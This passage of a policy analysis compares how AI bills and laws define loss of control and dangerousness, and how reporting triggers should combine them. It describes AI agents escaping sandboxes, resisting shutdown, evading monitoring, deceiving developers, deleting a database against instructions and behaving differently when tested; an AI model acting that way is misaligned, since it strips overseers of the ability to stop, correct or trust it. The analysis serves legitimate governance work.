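| Somebody releases an agent with orders to resist every attempt to stop it, and nobody can | Yes | Yes | Yes, once it subverts a shutdown | Unclear, because its operator intended the goal |
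| A hospital's staff can no longer manage without its scheduling system | Arguably | No | No | No |

Only the EU code clearly covers a loss of the ability to control a system when there is no misconduct. Bengio and colleagues' definition is the narrowest, but it covers a deliberately released agent regardless of what its operator intended. The Singapore document also treats deliberate release as a way to lose control. Only the Kill Switch Act expressly mentions a system's access to its own weights. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would cover such access only through its more general items.

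The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is the broadest, since it covers any departure from a rule, however small. Its last item covers a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". A court might read "otherwise" to mean that the first six items also require harm to humanity, in which case the definition would exclude almost every malfunction it now seems to cover. The bill also defines "scheming behavior" separately, although much of it overlaps with subverting oversight. These drafting problems matter less than they would elsewhere, because the definition mainly determines what a federal testing programme must study, and officials could not use it to shut anything down.

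### An undefined phrase in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require developers to report a "loss of control", but neither defines it. The omission is more surprising in the FRONTIER Act because its U.S. House text has 22 numbered definitions, including "affiliate" and "property". The text lists the incident only as "Loss of control of such model." The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office repeats the phrase without explaining it.

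California's omission matters less, because its law also requires the loss of control to cause death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such limit. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a Future of Privacy Forum comparison, found that a June draft of another federal bill had also dropped the state laws' requirement of actual harm.

In *Congress moves at tech pace*, one reader who is not a lawyer took the FRONTIER Act's loss-of-control phrase to include any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox, an isolated environment for experiments. That interpretation is plausible, but a developer's lawyer could reply that staff who close the sandbox within minutes never lost control.

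The rest of the bill gives some indication of what "loss of control" covers. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading control". Courts often assume that different words have different meanings, so "loss of control" may include accidents in which the model does not evade control. It probably does not include stolen weights, because the bill lists theft as a separate incident. This is little guidance for a company that has 72 hours to decide whether to report.

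A short definition of loss of control in the statute, which an agency could refine, would be better than leaving the definition entirely to the agency or failing to assign it clearly. Legislators may prefer to delegate a new technical term because an agency can update it faster than Congress can, but the agency may take years to settle on a definition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there is still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to write rules on what counts as a substantial modification of a model, but it has no matching instruction for loss of control, so it is unclear who would define that term.

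### Apollo Research's scale

Stix and colleagues propose three grades of loss of control instead of a single definition. *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction. The grades depend on severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

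To build the scale, the researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. They kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. About half the estimates came from existing studies of similar events, and the rest were rough calculations of their own. They then converted each dollar figure to a score out of 100:

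score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The top of the scale, $550 trillion, represents extinction. The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. The researchers got this figure by adjusting for inflation a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached that amount. Eight of the 12 scenarios qualified as bounded loss of control, including two pandemics, a war and an economic disruption. The other four were extinction scenarios and therefore qualified as strict loss of control.

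The researchers infer from this that "loss of control" does not cover events below the $1.4 billion line, or anything that has happened so far. For example, a coding system wiped a company's database against explicit instructions, and they would call that a deviation. They also argue for reading the EU code this way, because it treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market.

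The argument about the EU code is sound, but the scenarios are weak support for the boundary. The smallest caused about $30 billion of damage, so a boundary at $10 million or $20 billion would have sorted all 12 the same way. The lack of small scenarios may also reflect what writers choose to describe more than what the term means, since people who write about the future of AI seldom describe minor malfunctions. Extinction may be overrepresented too, as the researchers acknowledge, because its cost is unusually easy to calculate. They present the boundaries as rough guides and leave out gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over society, because they consider it too uncertain to estimate.

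A bigger limitation is that the researchers used the same dollar figure for both severity and persistence. They reasoned that events that are harder to interrupt last longer and cost more, which is often true. But this gives every scenario the same score on both axes, so the graph plots only one measurement.

### Whether severity brings dangerousness back in

Severity measures harm, so a grade based on it partly measures dangerousness. Because the Apollo scale combines the axes, its grades don't reliably show whether a system can be stopped. Suppose the weak agent on its isolated computer ignores every stop command for three days. The published scale would class this as a deviation, even though nobody could stop the agent. A trading agent that lost $50 billion in four minutes but stopped at the first command would score about 73 for persistence.

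A definition with a severity threshold of $1.4 billion would exclude all the deviations that Stix and colleagues accept may be "canaries in the coal mine". The case for including severity is still respectable, because they also worry about "crying wolf", and policymakers tend to mean something catastrophic when they say "loss of control".

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also mixes dangerousness and loss of control in its scale of warning levels. At level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed, corrective measures don't work, and there is large-scale harm to people, the economy and national security. An official would not know where to put a system that met the first two criteria but had not yet hurt anyone.

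A drafter who wants grades can base them on persistence alone, by asking what it took to regain control:

1. The operator's normal stop command worked, but late.
2. The operator failed, and the developer had to step in.
3. The developer failed too, and an outside company had to cut off power, computing or network access.
4. Nobody has managed to stop the system.

The weak agent would reach the fourth grade and the trading agent would not reach the first. Harm would still matter, but under the dangerousness condition. Bengio and colleagues' phrase "extremely costly" is compatible with this approach if "costly" refers to regaining control and not to the damage in the meantime.

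### Accounts from engineering and philosophy

Safety engineers have studied loss of control for decades, mostly in systems with no AI. Barrett and colleagues use a method called STPA, which treats any operation as a loop in which a controller sends commands through an actuator to a process and a sensor reports back. The operation is safe while it stays within preset limits, and control is lost when it leaves them. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then map the loop, look for unsafe commands, and finally work out what could cause each one.

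For a company supervising an AI agent, the controller might be a member of staff, the sensor a dashboard, and the actuator a stop command. Control can fail because the dashboard shows yesterday's data, because the employee misunderstands what the agent is doing, or because the command arrives too late. It can fail even when every part works as designed. The Kill Switch Act's definition covers only misconduct by the agent, so it would miss most of these failures. A legal test based on preset limits would reward a developer for setting loose ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition, which refers to divergence from "authorized constraints", has the same weakness unless a regulator checks the constraints.

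In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) start from people rather than the machine, defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with disturbances; and subsystems whose goals fit the overall goal. People can therefore lose control without any AI system gaining it. If automated job applications flood a charity until it can no longer hire anyone, the charity has lost some control even though every system did what its user asked. This definition is too broad for a legal trigger, since bad weather could also cause a loss of control. But the drafters of the American bills would have avoided much of the vagueness if they had asked *who* is in control, and *at what level*, as Chin and colleagues insist on doing.

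A formal account by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, *Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms* (2023), concentrates on shutdown. In their model, an AI system acts, a person observes and may ask it to shut down, and the system then either complies or continues. They call a system "shutdown instructable" if three conditions hold:

- *Obedience:* the system shuts down when the person asks.
- *Vigilance:* the person asks whenever letting the system continue would leave them worse off.
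- *Caution:* the system has acted beforehand in such a way that shutting it down does not itself cause harm.

Carey and Everitt prove that a system with all three properties will not, on average, leave the person worse off than if it had never run. The guarantee fails if any one is missing. An obedient system is little help if its overseer is asleep or has been deceived, and stopping an agent halfway through a medical procedure could be worse than letting it finish.

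The Kill Switch Act addresses obedience directly by making interference with a shutdown instruction a covered incident. It partly addresses caution, because the Secretary must consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. It does less for vigilance, since it covers a system that hides from monitoring but requires only that a company be able to shut its system down, not that anyone monitor it. The proof also establishes safety only for the person giving the instructions, so a poisoner's perfectly obedient model could satisfy all three conditions. This is one more reason to keep a separate test for dangerousness.

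Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a different account of control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with weapons and self-driving cars in mind. They set two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for the results.

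On this view, people can control a system without being ready to intervene, but someone who presses a button without understanding the machine does not control it. A court would struggle to decide whether a model responds to moral reasons. Tracing is more practical, since a law could require a company to name someone who understands and answers for each high-risk deployment. But tracing works better as a condition for deploying a system than as a definition of an incident, because a deployment that nobody understood would fail the requirement from its first day.

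### Testing "unintended goal" on a software fault

Suppose an electricity company rents a large AI system from a leading developer and uses it to warn customers who are behind on their bills. After an update, the system reads 3 April as 4 March and sends 2,000 warnings to people who owe nothing. Ten minutes later, staff notice the complaints and stop the system on their first attempt.

This may be a "loss-of-control scenario" under the Kill Switch Act, although the same mistake in an ordinary billing program would not be called a loss of control. The company wanted to warn customers with overdue bills, and a regulator could argue that the system pursued a different goal. The developer would reply that the system had the correct goal but got the dates wrong. Both arguments are possible because the bill does not define "goal". The bill's examples include a system behaving contrary to its operator's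 instruction in a context relating to critical infrastructure, as this one did, which strengthens the regulator's case. If the regulator is right, the developer, which sells access to the system, must file a report, and the Secretary of Homeland Security may order the developer to act. The electricity company would have no duties under the bill, because it does not offer the system to anyone else.

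Distinguishing a wrong goal from a mistake is difficult even in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent went to the old location instead. During training, an agent whose goal was the coin would have behaved the same as one whose goal was to reach that spot. A regulator investigating a commercial system will rarely be able to run a similar test.

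The bill's supporters could defend its breadth by arguing that a dangerous system might have an unintended goal and that officials should hear about it early. But the number of cases is a problem. According to Bollinger and colleagues, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 credible incidents related to scheming in chatbot conversations that users had shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. Some would fall outside the bill, but users publish only a small share of their conversations. If simple mistakes counted as well, the serious cases would be hard to find.

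### A narrower clause

A narrower definition could leave out goals altogether:

> A loss of control occurs when, for more than one hour, the people with authority to stop a running copy of an AI system (a) try to stop or restrict it by a documented method and fail, or (b) cannot tell that they need to, because the system has disabled, evaded or deceived their monitoring.

The billing fault falls outside this clause because the staff's first attempt worked. The model that refuses to write malware is also outside it. An agent that escapes to servers nobody can reach is covered, whatever its goal and whether or not it has harmed anyone. The words "a running copy" deal with published weights. Somebody who lawfully downloads a model has authority over their own copy, so the developer's inability to stop that copy would not count as loss of control. A stolen copy would count once the developer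 had tried and failed to stop it, because a thief has no such authority. A drafter who covers theft elsewhere could exclude it here. Drafters would also have to decide how to treat conduct during testing.

The clause would not cover the Amazon Web Services agent if the deletion was over before anyone tried to intervene, nor would it cover the trading agent that lost $50 billion in four minutes. The dangerousness condition should cover fast damage on the trading agent's scale, but probably not a 13-hour outage. The clause also would not cover gradual dependence, or a broken stop command that nobody has tried to use.

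The clause's most serious drawback is that it misses early warnings. If an agent loosens its own safety rules and its operator reverses the change within a minute, the Kill Switch Act applies but this clause does not, even though the episode may reveal a fault that matters more in the next model. A separate duty to report specific acts, such as changing safety rules, tampering with monitoring or obtaining the system's own weights without permission, could cover most of these cases. Investigators can usually establish such acts from computer logs without deciding what the system was trying to achieve.

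The one-hour limit is a guess. An hour is a much longer time for an agent attacking computer networks than for one drafting a report. The statute could set one hour as the maximum and let the regulator set shorter limits for particular uses. Limits chosen by each developer would fit the differences between systems better, but a developer with a slow shutdown procedure could choose a week.

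## Joining the two conditions

Once a drafter has written both conditions, the words that join them determine which combinations of danger and control the law covers. There are three main structures:

- *Both required:* hazardous = dangerous AND out of control
- *Either sufficient:* hazardous = dangerous OR out of control
- *Loss of control as a route:* hazardous = large harm AND (weapons help OR unsupervised crime OR loss of control)

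If a law requires both dangerousness and loss of control, it covers an escaped agent that could disable a power grid. It does not cover an obedient model that helps make a chemical weapon, or a weak agent that ignores a stop command while it renames files. If either condition is sufficient, the law covers all three. The route structure covers the escaped agent and the obedient model but leaves out the weak agent, because renaming files does not cause large harm.

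The effect of the route structure depends on which routes it lists. If loss of control were the only route, a system would have to meet both conditions. If the list included every way of causing large harm, dangerousness alone would be enough. Each route that legislators add or remove therefore changes which systems under somebody's control the law covers.

### The structures in current laws and bills

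SB 53 uses the route structure for catastrophic risk. In the text CounselStack reproduces, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" is one of three routes to the required harm. A capable agent that has escaped control may therefore meet the definition before it hurts anyone.

The July 2025 draft analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had the same structure, but it required the harm to involve a "dangerous capability", such as the capacity to evade control. The enacted law refers instead to an incident in which the model is "doing" one of the listed things. The draft wording was arguably better, because evaluators can test for a capacity but not for a future incident. The draft also covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have helped a regulator treat hundreds of linked attacks as one event.

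The AI Kill Switch Act seems to make either condition sufficient, because a covered incident is "any of" four things. But three of the four are failures of control: interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring, and a loss-of-control scenario. The fourth, in the U.S. House of Representatives text, needs both large harm and conduct that a developer or operator did not intend. The real formula is closer to this:

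covered incident = loss of control OR (large harm AND unintended conduct)

The bill therefore has no branch for dangerousness alone. A reader who saw only the word "any" could easily think that it did.

The FRONTIER Act sets different tests for reporting and for emergency orders. Developers must report any loss of control, but an emergency order requires an imminent catastrophic risk, and evading control is only one way a model can create that risk. If an agent too weak to pose such a risk escaped, its developer would have to report the escape, but the Secretary could not suspend the model.

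The U.S. House of Representatives text also has an intermediate step. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary may require one of the very largest developers to obtain an extra assessment from a licensed evaluator. This is sensible when a model has escaped but it is unclear whether the model is dangerous, because an official can find out before deciding whether to stop it. The bill does not give the Under Secretary this power over smaller developers, whose models can also escape.

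### The injury requirement in reporting laws

SB 53's reporting requirements are much narrower than its provisions on risk, because a loss of control must be reported only if it kills or injures somebody. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same clause.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Loss of control | Theft of model weights | Model deceives its developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Superseded | Must cause death, injury or financial damage | No harm needed | No harm needed |
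| SB 53, final text | In force | Must cause death or injury | Must result in death or injury | Must show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, final text | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending | No harm needed | No harm needed | Must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

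California added the injury requirement for stolen weights late, in an amendment of September 5, 2025, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Although this requirement narrowed the law, the same amendment widened another part by lowering the casualty figure for catastrophic risk from 100 to 50. The sponsor's staff told the newspaper they could not say who had requested the individual edits. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows the injury requirement in place for both theft and loss of control.

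New York's original RAISE Act had a broader test. It defined a safety incident as critical harm, or an event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Willkie (2025). A spokesman for the bill's author told San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that had not yet led to harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. It aligned key definitions with California's but kept a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

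The definitions in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) fit poorly with its findings. The findings describe timely reports as essential if authorities are to learn of "ongoing and emerging risks", but under the definitions an escape that has injured nobody is usually not reportable. For an escape, the 72-hour deadline therefore usually starts only after someone has been injured, which limits its use.

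Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the act as modelled largely on the California and New York laws, and it repeats both definitions almost word for word. The act adds that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold, but those incidents must also meet the injury test.

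Uniform wording lets a company use one procedure in all three states, but it also means that the three legislatures have repeated the same late compromise.

The injury requirement can cover a minor incident and exclude a more serious one. If a frontier model running a warehouse robot ignores a stop command and bruises a worker's arm, the developer must report it, because a bruise is a bodily injury. If another model copies itself to a thousand outside servers and does nothing further, the loss-of-control clause does not apply, because no one is injured. The deception clause might apply, but only if the model had also deceived its developer.

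The need to show causation adds further delay. If an escaped agent corrupts hospital records and a patient dies three weeks later, there may be no critical safety incident until the death, and then only if someone can connect the death to the agent.

San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* adds that the same definitions limit what employees can report with legal protection. It says three of the four incident types require injury or death. This slightly overstates the requirement, because property damage alone can satisfy the clause on a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but a report made after a billion dollars of damage would also come too late to be an early warning.

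The deception clause requires evidence of increased risk but no injury. The legislature could easily repair the clauses on loss of control and theft by using the same words. This would restore something close to New York's original test, though it might still exclude a weak agent, whose failure does not obviously increase the risk of a catastrophe.

### The case for loss of control as a sufficient trigger

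Supporters of a trigger with no harm requirement mostly argue that it provides early warning. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* argues that governments need to hear about incidents such as losing control of an agent so that they can intervene before a catastrophe. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told San Francisco Public Press that the theft of a model's weights is itself a red flag because it makes the whole model insecure and could be a sign of lost control.

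Since one injury is far below 50, SB 53's clause can give some warning, but only if small harms come before large ones. Machinery often causes harm in that order, so a factory may have many minor accidents before a fatal one. But if an AI agent avoided attention until it could do great damage, the first injury might be part of the catastrophe.

Late harm may also be irreversible. People who still control a system can stop it after the first injury and prevent a second, but they may be unable to do so once they have lost control. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted an international scientific report's warning that waiting for stronger evidence could "make mitigation impossible" if capabilities jumped suddenly. The same passage warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. This second warning is a good reason to avoid expensive early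 measures, but a much weaker reason to avoid a short confidential report.

A failure of control is also easier to prove than a forecast of harm, because an engineer can show from the logs that a stop command failed.

### The case against, with replies

The most common practical objection is that regulators would receive too many trivial reports. Penalties make this worse. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that fails to report could owe up to $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill does not define loss of control, so a careful lawyer would advise the company to report everything. American financial institutions, which also face penalties for failing to report, filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023, and many were of little use to investigators.

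A large number of reports would be a burden under the FRONTIER Act, because the Under Secretary must review every report from a developer. The Kill Switch Act's clause on "de minimis" violations excuses a company that corrects a trivial breach, such as filing a report slightly late, within 30 days. The clause does not solve the problem, because it does not remove trivial incidents from the definition.

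A better reply is to match the form of the report to the severity of the failure. A developer could send an individual report when an agent leaves its permitted network, tampers with monitoring or resists repeated attempts to stop it, and could cover lesser failures in a periodic summary. Large developers already have to send regular summaries of the risks from internal use, so the extra work would be modest.

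False alarms create paperwork, and officials who have investigated 50 harmless escapes may take the next one less seriously. A leaked report could also frighten the public or damage a company without good reason. Confidentiality helps with leaks, but to keep officials from tiring of false alarms, the report needs one or two facts that let them sort it quickly, such as which tools and networks the system could reach and whether the developer has stopped it. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act requires little beyond the date, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, although the Under Secretary could ask for more by regulation.

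The objection that worries me-too regulators least, and should worry them most, concerns the developer's reluctance to look.

A state that copies its neighbour's clause can easily overlook how companies will detect incidents. If developers must report control failures, those with poor monitoring will look safer because they detect fewer. An injury requirement reduces this distortion, because victims and hospitals notice injuries whether or not the developer does.

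Aviation offers a partial answer. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. An AI law could promise not to use a prompt report of a harmless failure as grounds for a fine. The promise should not cover the carelessness behind a failure that hurt people, since a company can plan around an immunity more easily than a pilot can. The law would also need a separate duty to monitor, because immunity does not give a company a reason to report if it never looks for failures.

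A developer that wants fewer reportable escapes can train its model not to attempt them, but this training may instead produce a model that attempts them only when nobody is monitoring. Either result would reduce the number of reports, and an official could not tell from the numbers which one had occurred. No reporting rule can fix this, so a falling count of incidents is poor evidence of safety unless outside testers find the same trend.

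### An invented example with 1,000 events

Suppose developers log 1,000 unusual events in a year. All the numbers here are invented. With hindsight, an expert panel sorts the events into the four combinations and decides which ones officials needed to know about.

| Combination | Events | Events officials needed to know about |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, under control | 60 | 30 |
| Dangerous, out of control | 10 | 10 |
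| Harmless, out of control | 130 | 20 |
| Harmless, under control | 800 | 0 |

The 20 important events in the third row are harmless failures that revealed a fault also present in more capable models. To count the results for the route structure, suppose that 40 of the 60 dangerous but controlled events, including 24 of the 30 important ones, involved help with weapons of mass destruction. The other 20 involved hacking under a criminal's close supervision, which is not on SB 53's list. All ten dangerous systems that were out of control had evaded control.

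A false alarm is a report that officials did not need, and a miss is an important event that nobody had to report.

| Structure | Reports | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Loss of control as a route | 50 | 16 | 26 |
| Loss of control alone | 140 | 110 | 30 |
| Either sufficient | 200 | 140 | 0 |

Whatever the numbers, requiring both conditions can never produce more reports than accepting either, and it always misses a dangerous model that is obedient. With these numbers, loss of control alone works poorly because it adds many weak agents and still leaves out all 60 dangerous systems that people controlled. A legislature that wants early warning therefore also needs to make dangerousness sufficient for reporting.

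The choice between the route structure and "either" depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Accepting either condition produces 124 more false alarms and 26 fewer misses, so it is worthwhile if a miss is at least about five times as bad as a false alarm. That requirement is easy to meet for a confidential report, where a false alarm may take a few days of staff time, but much harder to meet for an order that shuts down a popular model.

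The result also depends on how often a weak agent's failure is a real warning, which nobody knows. If only 2 of the 130 harmless failures were real warnings, instead of 20, a miss would have to be about 18 times as harmful. A report would probably still be justified, but an order based on such a failure would be even harder to defend.

An injury requirement does worse than any row in the table. If 3 of the 140 control failures injured someone, and all 3 were important, SB 53's loss-of-control clause would produce 3 reports and miss the other 27 important control failures. Its other clauses might cover some of those 27, but only where there was deception or a catastrophe.

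### Dangerous things that escape

Since the 1860s, English law has had a rule of liability that requires both a dangerous thing and an escape. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, a mill owner had contractors build a reservoir, and the water burst through old mine shafts into a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable in 1868, although he had not been careless. It approved the rule that anyone who keeps on their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in at their own risk.

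*Read v Lyons* shows how the second requirement can defeat an injured person's claim. Norah Read was inspecting a munitions factory for the government in 1942 when a shell exploded and injured her. She did not allege negligence, and the House of Lords rejected her claim in 1946 because nothing had escaped from the premises that the company controlled. The shell was highly dangerous, and the owner of a damaged house outside the fence would have had a stronger case. A law that required both conditions for AI would leave people harmed by a dangerous model that stayed under its operator's control in much the same position as Read.

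The rule makes people liable without fault, and several of the judges in the House of Lords did not want to extend such liability without a clear limit. Victims could still sue for negligence. The escape requirement is more defensible as a limit on strict liability than as a general test of hazard. Even for strict liability, American tort law generally makes people who carry on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, liable whether or not anything escapes.

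The English test is worth copying in one respect, which is that whether something has left premises under the defendant's control is a fairly plain question of fact. An AI law could use the boundary of a developer's authorised network in the same way, but it would have to deal with deliberate release separately. In a 1985 case about police who fired a gas canister into a shop, an English trial judge thought the rule did not apply to intentional releases. A developer that published its model's weights could make the same argument about a statute that used the word "escape".

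### Dangerous dogs

Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 makes either condition sufficient, through separate offences. Section 1 restricts particular types, such as the pit bull terrier and the Japanese tosa, however well the owner controls the dog. Section 3 makes it an offence for a dog of any type to be "dangerously out of control".

The definition of "dangerously out of control" is more useful for AI than the list of types. A dog meets it when there are grounds for reasonable apprehension that it will injure somebody, whether or not it does. The definition excludes a spaniel that ignores its owner's whistle while chasing a leaf, but it covers a large dog that charges at a child, even if somebody catches the dog in time. The test thus excludes trivial disobedience without requiring an injury, a balance that neither SB 53 nor the Kill Switch Act achieves.

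The section on types has attracted more criticism. Animal charities have long argued that a dog's type is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, and that the list diverts attention from owners. The government still added the XL Bully in 2023 after a series of fatal attacks. Courts can exempt a dog of a listed type if it would not endanger the public, considering its temperament and whether its owner is fit to keep it. Exempted dogs normally have to wear a muzzle and a lead in public.

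This is a reasonable pattern for a dangerousness branch in an AI law. The list covers systems before they do harm, and the exemption allows for mistakes in the list. A court can judge a dog's temperament from its behaviour with some confidence, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. An exemption for an AI system should therefore rest on limits to what the system can do, with good behaviour only as supporting evidence.

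A reporting law could borrow the dog test by covering a loss of control when there are reasonable grounds to expect serious harm from that system, or from a more capable one with the same fault. Suppose that, in the invented example, this wording covered 40 of the 130 harmless control failures, including 18 of the 20 important ones. Counting the dangerous systems as well, officials would receive 110 reports, 52 of them false alarms, and would miss 2 important cases. These numbers depend on the assumption, but any filter that separates important failures from the rest even moderately well would improve on the "either" rule without missing as many important cases as an injury requirement.

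### Chemical accidents

The EU's Seveso III Directive, which governs sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals, requires both conditions for a "major accident". The event, such as a major emission, fire or explosion, must result from "uncontrolled developments". It must also involve a dangerous substance and lead to serious danger to human health or the environment, immediate or delayed, inside or outside the site.

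This definition is less restrictive than it looks. It requires serious danger but not actual injury, and it covers danger inside the site, so it avoids the result in *Read v Lyons*.

The directive sets further tests for accidents that national governments must notify to the European Commission. An accident qualifies if it kills one person, or if it is a fire, explosion or accidental discharge involving at least 5% of the quantity of a substance that would put a site in the stricter of the directive's two tiers. Governments should also notify near misses of particular technical interest, even if they meet none of the numerical thresholds. For AI, the equivalent of the 5% rule might be a short list of events that count without proof of injury, such as an agent gaining administrator access to an outside company's network.

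Seveso III bases precautions on dangerousness alone and adds loss of control only to identify accidents. An operator must notify the authorities and plan for accidents because of the amount of dangerous substances on the site, even if it has perfect control over the tanks. Chemical regulators have an advantage because they can weigh a substance, while an AI regulator has to infer danger from tests.

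### Which structure suits which consequence

A law that requires developers to assess their models should require them to examine dangerousness and controllability separately, and a bad result on either should be enough to require further work. The state laws only partly do this. The New York State Senate and Illinois General Assembly texts require large developers to address models that circumvent oversight mechanisms, but only as a source of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer could therefore decide that its model was too weak to cause a catastrophe and never examine whether anyone could stop it.

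Reporting also works best when either condition is enough to require it, with something like the dog test narrowing the loss-of-control condition. An injury makes the event more urgent and should shorten the deadline, but a report should be required even if no one is hurt.

An emergency order requires a risk of large harm, so the route structure fits, provided that the list of routes includes harm under human direction. Loss of control should affect how much proof the government needs. Officials can take a few days to gather better evidence if a developer can still stop its model, but if the developer has already failed to stop it, they should be able to act on weaker evidence of danger because they may not get another chance to act.

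Partial control failures call for narrower orders. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary tie a restriction to specified safeguards, so an order could allow a model to run only while its monitoring worked. After a complete escape, the developer may be unable to carry out any order, so a drafter should add a power to direct the cloud companies whose computers the system is using.

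A ban is a special case because it applies before anyone has built the system, so no one can have lost control of it yet. The ban therefore has to rely on dangerousness, preferably through precursor capabilities. Banning only systems that are both dangerous and uncontrollable would require prosecutors to prove that a system which may not exist could not be controlled, although it would let society keep the benefits of controllable systems. A licensing rule can reach the same result more practically by prohibiting the dangerous capability unless the developer first shows the regulator that people can stop the system.

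Requiring both conditions best suits strict liability of the kind in *Rylands v Fletcher*. It could be fair to make a developer pay for the damage when its dangerous system escapes, even if the developer took every reasonable precaution, because it chose to create the risk and the victims did not. When a system causes harm while following someone's instructions, ordinary negligence law can divide the blame between that person and the developer.

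## Testing for dangerousness

However a law combines dangerousness and loss of control, someone has to test each model for both. Dangerousness is difficult to test because evaluators cannot let someone try to kill 50 people with a model's help. They have to measure something harmless and estimate the danger from that.

### From a statutory harm to a test

The usual method is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do or help a person do. For biological weapons, the procedure might go as follows:

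1. *Turn the statutory harm into a threat scenario.* The law refers to help with a biological weapon. The scenario specifies who gets the help and what they start with, such as a student with no laboratory experience, two months and some basic equipment.
2. *Name the ability that the scenario needs.* Here the model has to coach a beginner through practical laboratory work, which is different from answering exam questions about viruses.
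3. *Choose a measurable stand-in.* Beginners could try to make a harmless virus by similar techniques, with and without the model.
4. *Set a threshold and a safety margin.* If a rise of 10 percentage points in the success rate would be unacceptable, the developer might act at 5 points, in case the test understates the model's ability.
5. *Test with a serious effort to draw the ability out.* Evaluators call this elicitation. It can include better prompts, extra tools, more computing time and further training that removes the model's refusals.
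6. *State the decision rule in advance*, including what happens if the result is unclear.

The third step usually requires the biggest compromise. A written test is cheap and easy to repeat but very unlike the scenario, while a laboratory trial resembles it more closely but takes months.

The threshold has to come before the test because a company that already knows the score can set the threshold just above it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) adds that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. CSET explains that the EU's voluntary code lets companies choose their own acceptable level but requires them to define it beforehand. The code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), also lets a company update its framework if it records how and why, so CSET slightly overstates the rule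 when it says companies cannot adjust the level as a release approaches.

### Who does each step

| Step | EU code (voluntary, in use) | FRONTIER Act (pending) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | The developer, for each systemic risk it identifies | The developer, though the bill does not mention scenarios |
| Ability | The developer | The developer |
| Stand-in | The developer | The developer, and a licensed verifier for the very largest companies |
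| Threshold and margin | The developer, which must include a margin | The developer, with no mention of a margin |
| Testing | The developer, usually with independent evaluators | The developer and a third party, plus the verifier for the very largest companies |
| Decision | The developer, which may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable | The developer, unless Commerce issues an emergency order |

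Under both texts, developers do most of the testing. The EU code limits their discretion mainly by specifying the process they must follow. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), every company must examine four risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, and its safety margins must allow for tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities and for abilities that emerge later.

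The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions to the code's requirement that companies use outside evaluators. A company is exempt if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first exception is sensible, but the second is risky because evaluators may be scarcest when the model is newest and hardest to test. A better rule would let a company that cannot find evaluators proceed only if it gave the model to a government testing body.

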